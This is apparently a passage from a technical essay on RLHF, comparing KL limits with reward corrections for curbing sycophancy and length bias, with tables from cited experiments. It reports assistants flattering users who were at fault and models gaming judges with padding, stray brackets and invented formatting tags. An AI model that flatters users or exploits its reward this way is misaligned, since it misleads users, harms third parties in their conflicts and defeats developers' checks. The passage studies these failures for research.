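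Still, the result suggests that automated evaluators overrate length more than people do. An assistant that gains from this excess is exploiting the evaluator, so at least some verbosity is exploitation in the strict sense. With affirmation, however, the human ratings themselves favored the worse advice. A developer could therefore expect more human ratings to help with length, but they might reinforce flattery.

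### What a tolerable cost would mean

Whether the remaining bias is tolerable, as the bounded-exploitation reading holds, depends first on whom it harms. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the user was satisfied and more likely to come back, which also suits the company. The harm fell partly on the other person in the user's conflict, who was less likely to receive an apology and who never rates the answer. A reward built from users' ratings leaves that person out, however accurately the judge learns it.

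The number of users matters as much as the rate. OpenAI reported roughly 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. Suppose one in a hundred of them asks each week about a conflict in which they were at fault, and preference training raises the share of these cases in which the assistant takes their side from 4 to 5 percent. This requires a KL of about 0.001 nats on those prompts, far too little for a developer to notice. The increase adds 50,000 conversations a week in which the assistant wrongly affirms the user. If the difference between 75 and 50 percent carried over from the experiment, 12,500 fewer people would apologize each week, or 650,000 a year. It may well not carry over, since participants wrote those letters about conflicts they had only imagined, and the alternative reply told them outright that they were wrong.

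Large totals do not settle whether this is exploitation either. In tests by Borisov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 100 characters more than necessary, which takes around five seconds to read. If 500 million people each read one such answer a week, they would spend almost 700,000 hours on padding. No single reader loses enough to complain about, and some may want the extra detail. Wrong affirmation is rarer, but it can end a friendship, and it could do much more harm in a conversation about stopping a medicine.

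Supporters of the bounded-exploitation reading can weigh these harms against the benefits of training. Suppose preference training makes one answer in ten clearly better and each user asks only one question a week. That gives 50 million better answers against the 50,000 additional wrong affirmations. Training is worth having unless the harm from a wrong affirmation is more than 1,000 times the benefit of an ordinary improvement. Many people would accept that trade when the affirmations concern quarrels between housemates.

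They can add that some agreement is useful. A user who is right should be told so, and a user who blames themselves for something that was not their fault should be told it was not. An assistant that learned to avoid all agreement would fail both users, and Anthropic has reported that a model it had made less sycophantic gave slightly more discouraging replies. Detail can be useful too, since a beginner may need an explanation that an expert would skip.

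This defense is sound, but it depends on the size of the increase. If training had raised the rate of wrong affirmation from 5 to 51 percent, the average rate Cheng and colleagues measured, it would have added 2.3 million wrong affirmations a week. The harm would then outweigh the good if a wrong affirmation did more than about 22 times as much harm as an ordinary improvement did good. The KL divergence would be at least 0.86 nats on those prompts, but under 0.01 nats on average across all prompts if they made up one in a hundred. A KL budget of 1 nat would allow either increase, so we can't tell which trade a developer made just from knowing that it kept within its budget.

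The calculation also compares a trained assistant with one that had no preference training, but developers have other choices. If they could keep the 50 million better answers without the wrong affirmations, for example by changing what the judge rewards, the size of the gain would not justify accepting the harm.

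## Whether correcting the reward works better than tightening the limit

A developer who wants an assistant to side with mistaken users less often can raise the KL penalty β or change what the judge rewards. If changing the reward reduces this behaviour while the KL budget stays the same, the judge's flaws were a main cause.

Raising the KL penalty β weakens the pull towards flattery and the pull towards correct answers in the same proportion, while changing the reward can, in principle, reduce flattery alone. Suppose a judge scores agreeing answers 0.2 points higher on average than corrections. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, all of it from real differences in quality. The reference model agrees 10 percent of the time.

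| Setting | Agreement | Gain in quality (points) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 45% | 0.40 | 2.41 |
| β = 1 | 12% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.1, minus 0.2 points for agreeing | 10% | 0.40 | 2.00 |

The tighter limit removes most of the added agreement but also nine tenths of the improvement, while the corrected reward removes all of the added agreement and keeps the improvement. These are the most favorable conditions for correction, because the developer recognizes agreement perfectly and the score has no other errors.

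### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement more common. They consider every model that agrees with a user's false belief no more often than the reference model does, and pick the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. Developers would get this model by running ordinary training with λ points subtracted from each answer that agrees with the false belief. With β as the price of KL, the required penalty is

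λ* = max{ 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) },

where m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights e^(r/β) of the agreeing answers and of the rest. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−λ/β), which cancels the factor m₁/m₀ that training would otherwise apply to the odds of agreement. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to confirm that 17 times 6 is 112. The reference model agrees 20 percent of the time, and every correction scores 1 point. Half of the agreeing answers are curt and score 0.8, and half are warm and score 1.6. At β = 0.5, m₁ is 14.7 and m₀ is 7.4, so λ* is 0.5 · log 2.0, or 0.35 points. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 33 percent, while subtracting λ* from the score of each agreeing answer keeps it at 20 percent. Agreeing answers score only 0.2 points more than corrections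 on average, but subtracting only that gap would let agreement rise to 25 percent, because training gives extra weight to the high-scoring warm answers.

The right penalty, λ*, also changes with the limit, from 0.35 points at β = 0.5 to 0.53 at β = 0.1. A developer who loosened β from 0.5 to 0.1 but kept the penalty at 0.35 would end up with a model that agrees 61 percent of the time. The penalty doesn't change the judge's preferences among agreeing answers. At β = 0.5, warm answers grow from half to 83 percent of the agreeing answers, so a user who gets a wrong confirmation is more likely to get an enthusiastic one.

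Shapira and colleagues think that using a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation and would likely generalize poorly, so they propose a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both versions need an automatic detector of agreement. The detector will make mistakes because people often imply their views instead of stating them, and training against it may exploit those mistakes.

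Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. As evidence that it works, they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Such a signal can come from a linear probe, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from others. Best-of-N only selects among answers that the reference model already gives, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the assistant can drift towards answers that the probe misclassifies. Shapira and colleagues add that a developer who can detect a behaviour can reduce it fairly easily, but that it is harder to determine how much else training loses in the process, which they leave to future work.

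### A sycophancy score in a commercial assistant

OpenAI published the best-known before-and-after comparison for GPT-5, which it trained with a sycophancy score as one of the rewards. GPT-5 was about two thirds less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the company's offline test, and the drop was slightly larger in early tests with real users. The result from real users is more persuasive because a model trained against a sycophancy score may do well on a similar test without behaving differently elsewhere.

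This is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the two approaches. GPT-5 was a new model, and OpenAI has not published a KL budget for either model. Some of the drop could have come from different data or a tighter limit.

Blank and colleagues' experiments with small open models are better controlled. They held β fixed and found that reversing the preference labels nearly eliminated capitulation. A tighter limit could not have done this, because it only pulls a model back towards its starting rate of capitulation.

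### What probes remove from current judges

Correcting a judge requires a way to change one preference without damaging the rest. *One Bias After Another* tries a simple one on five public reward models, four of which were at or near the top of a public leaderboard. The researchers collect the judge's internal activations on pairs of answers that differ in one property, such as a long and a short version of the same correct solution. The average difference gives a direction p, and they remove it from each activation h before the judge computes a score:

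h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The judge needs no retraining.

On school mathematics problems, the oldest judge overrated long solutions. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained not to favour length, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases. All five judges also penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began with an admission of doubt, and the correction recovered part of the loss.

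Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together only slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the researchers used the length-corrected judges to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. This gain is small, but it appears in answers selected by optimization.

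The same method did not work on sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each judge answered correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal judge would always prefer a right suggestion and never a wrong one.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
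| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Removing an agreement direction could not reduce wrong agreement without also reducing correct agreement or causing some other loss. The researchers conclude that the judges represent agreement together with useful information. This complicates the case for a probe penalty, because an assistant that stops confirming correct answers can look less sycophantic on a test that contains only false claims. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by applying their penalty only when the user is wrong. In practice, the detector would have to determine whether the user is right, and these judges stop judging this correctly after a mere suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

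The table also bears on the strong form of the sufficiency claim, that developers should pick the most accurate judge and not worry about exploitability. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B are both 8-billion-parameter judges with strong leaderboard results, but one prefers a user's wrong answer more than twice as often as the other. A developer could greatly reduce the reward for sycophancy by testing judges for it before choosing one.

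### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues report the best evidence against correcting one flaw at a time. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Skywork-Llama-8B, from the table above, scored the answers, and β was 0.02 in every run. They subtracted λ points from the score per 100 tokens of answer and tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each setting.

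| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and more often wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The harm on these measures therefore came from the length correction rather than from training against an uncorrected judge under a KL penalty.

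Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to hedging. Judges already tend to mark down expressions of doubt, and a length penalty discourages them further because they take up tokens. Shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to work out a fact, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to the reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would choose an answer with that lead 94 percent of the time. A smaller penalty on a larger model might do less damage. Results from one judge and one 3-billion-parameter model cannot establish how often corrections backfire, but they show that a correction can achieve its aim and still leave the assistant worse.

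### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the damage

Developers usually test a corrected judge on a benchmark of answers that someone else has already written. A simple case shows what such a test misses. Suppose the features of the reference model's answers, such as length and confidence, follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the judge's score is a weighted sum of them with weights w. The exact solution then shifts the average features by

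Σw / β.

Penalizing length can change how confident a model's answers sound, even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. At β = 1, subtracting half a point from the reward per standard deviation of length reduces length by 0.5 standard deviations and raises confidence by 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation were zero, confidence would not change, and if it were +0.5, confidence would fall.

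The side effect depends on the correlation in the reference model's answers. A benchmark contains different answers, with different correlations, so its results are the same whichever model the developer trains. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four reference models and keep the judge, the correction and the benchmark the same. Training succeeds with the first model, succeeds but adds a new bias with the second, trades one bias for another without improving quality with the third, and lowers quality with the fourth. Every score a developer could compute on the benchmark is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer in it.

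They also prove that a developer can tell the cases apart by comparing the models trained with and without the correction, on true quality and on each bias of concern. This comparison requires a measure of true quality, which developers seldom have, and it covers only the biases the developer chose to check.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published calibration that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. However, best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four newer judges now favoured shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the calibration. On mathematics problems, the calibration lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one judge.

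Of the 30 published corrections in the survey, five lowered quality in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better quality after optimization without measuring a stated set of other biases, and 13 did not measure quality after optimization at all. We can't tell from the survey how many of these methods reduced one bias while increasing another, but it does not imply that most of them fail.

A length penalty could increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. By the formula above, a length penalty would push such models towards endorsing the poster. In their GRPO runs, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

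The shift in the formula shrinks as β grows, whether it comes from the judge's original flaws or from a developer's attempt to fix them. A KL limit therefore also protects against bad corrections.

### Other ways to restrain training

Some researchers replace the KL penalty with a different restraint. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. They subtract a multiple of the squared gradient of the average reward from the training objective. This steers the model towards regions where small changes have little effect on the reward, without tying it to its starting point.

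The experiments involved training Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, with the strength of each method tuned separately. The AlpacaFarm rows give the share of comparisons won against reference answers, and the GSM8K rows give accuracy on school math problems.

| Task, reward and model size | Start | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, learned judge, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
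| AlpacaFarm, learned judge, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, learned judge, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

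The KL penalty helped whenever the judge was fallible. The clearest case is the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a language model as judge, whose score collapsed to 1.9 percent without a penalty. In similar runs, Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags. With a rule-based check, the KL penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every comparison.

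They also tested resetting the reference model to the current model at regular intervals. In theory, i rounds of this give the same optimum as dividing β by i, because each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β). In practice, a 1-billion-parameter summarizer trained with resets won 78.1 percent of comparisons, versus 62.2 percent when trained with an ordinary KL penalty, and no fixed β they tried matched the resets. So the path training takes matters, as well as the size of the budget.

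Neither method was tested on sycophancy, and the gradient penalty would probably do little about it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A judge that adds a small bonus to any answer that agrees with the user creates such a region, because rewording the flattery doesn't change the bonus.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change both the reward model and the limit. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a short internal code that keeps information that predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. During reinforcement learning, they penalize answers whose codes lie far from those of the SFT model's answers. The wording of an answer can then change freely as long as its code stays close to those of the SFT model's answers.

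Their results include a direct comparison between a corrected reward model with no KL penalty and an ordinary reward model with one. The table gives the percentages of comparisons won and lost, as judged by GPT-4 and excluding ties.

| Model | Corrected judge alone against ordinary judge with KL: helpfulness | Same: harmlessness | Code penalty against KL, both with corrected judge: helpfulness | Same: harmlessness |
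|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64–10 | 35–28 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63–12 | 25–27 | 62–17 | 32–26 |
| Mistral 7B | 71–9 | 38–33 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62–15 | 30–38 | 51–17 | 32–28 |

On requests for help, the corrected reward model with no penalty beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by a wide margin. On harmful requests, where Miao and colleagues still found signs of exploitation, the two were nearly even, and Qwen did better with the ordinary reward model and the KL penalty. The corrected reward model did best with a penalty, and the code penalty worked better than the KL penalty throughout.

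Their method discards only patterns that do not predict people's choices, so if annotators reliably prefer agreement, the judge will keep that preference.

Removing a known bias from the reward model can also fail badly when little else restrains training. *ODIN*, whose sweep over β traded length against quality, introduced a reward model that scores length separately so that training can ignore the length score. When Fu and colleagues used this kind of reward model in their PPO runs, the answers grew to four times the length of the SFT model's, about twice the growth they had seen with the uncorrected reward model, and won none of the comparisons.

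A bounded reward worked in the same runs. Fu and colleagues replaced the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. The resulting model won 71 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with the SFT model, and its answers were about a third longer. Bounding the reward acts much like a KL limit that tightens as scores rise. The slope of σ is 0.25 when the answer's score matches the reference and 0.045 when it is 3 points higher, so a further gain in r counts as if the KL coefficient β were 4 times larger in the first case and 22 times larger in the second. This method doesn't require knowing which bias is inflating the score.

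### What is left of "secondary"

These results support a narrow version of the claim that KL budgets are enough. When a judge is easy to exploit, training needs some restraint before any reward correction, because the judge's errors can otherwise ruin the model, and correcting a single bias may not prevent that. A KL penalty is an adequate restraint, though not the best available. Calling reward correction "secondary" is fair if it means that developers first make training stable and then look for particular biases.

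For sycophancy, correcting the reward and tightening the limit can't be ranked by importance because they do different things. In the formula Σw/β, the limit scales every change by the same factor, and of the two, only the reward determines the direction. Tightening the limit by raising β cannot correct a habit that the SFT model already has. Changing the reward can, but the correction uses KL, so a developer who has good reason to trust it may need to loosen the limit.

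The same developer has to be sure that the correction hasn't made something else worse, which is hard. A length penalty can be exact because tokens are easy to count, but it can still damage confidence and accuracy. The bias may also survive in the implicit reward after a penalty has shortened the answers, as it seemed to in Park and colleagues' models. Sycophancy is hard even to measure, because the developer must separate deserved from undeserved agreement with the user.
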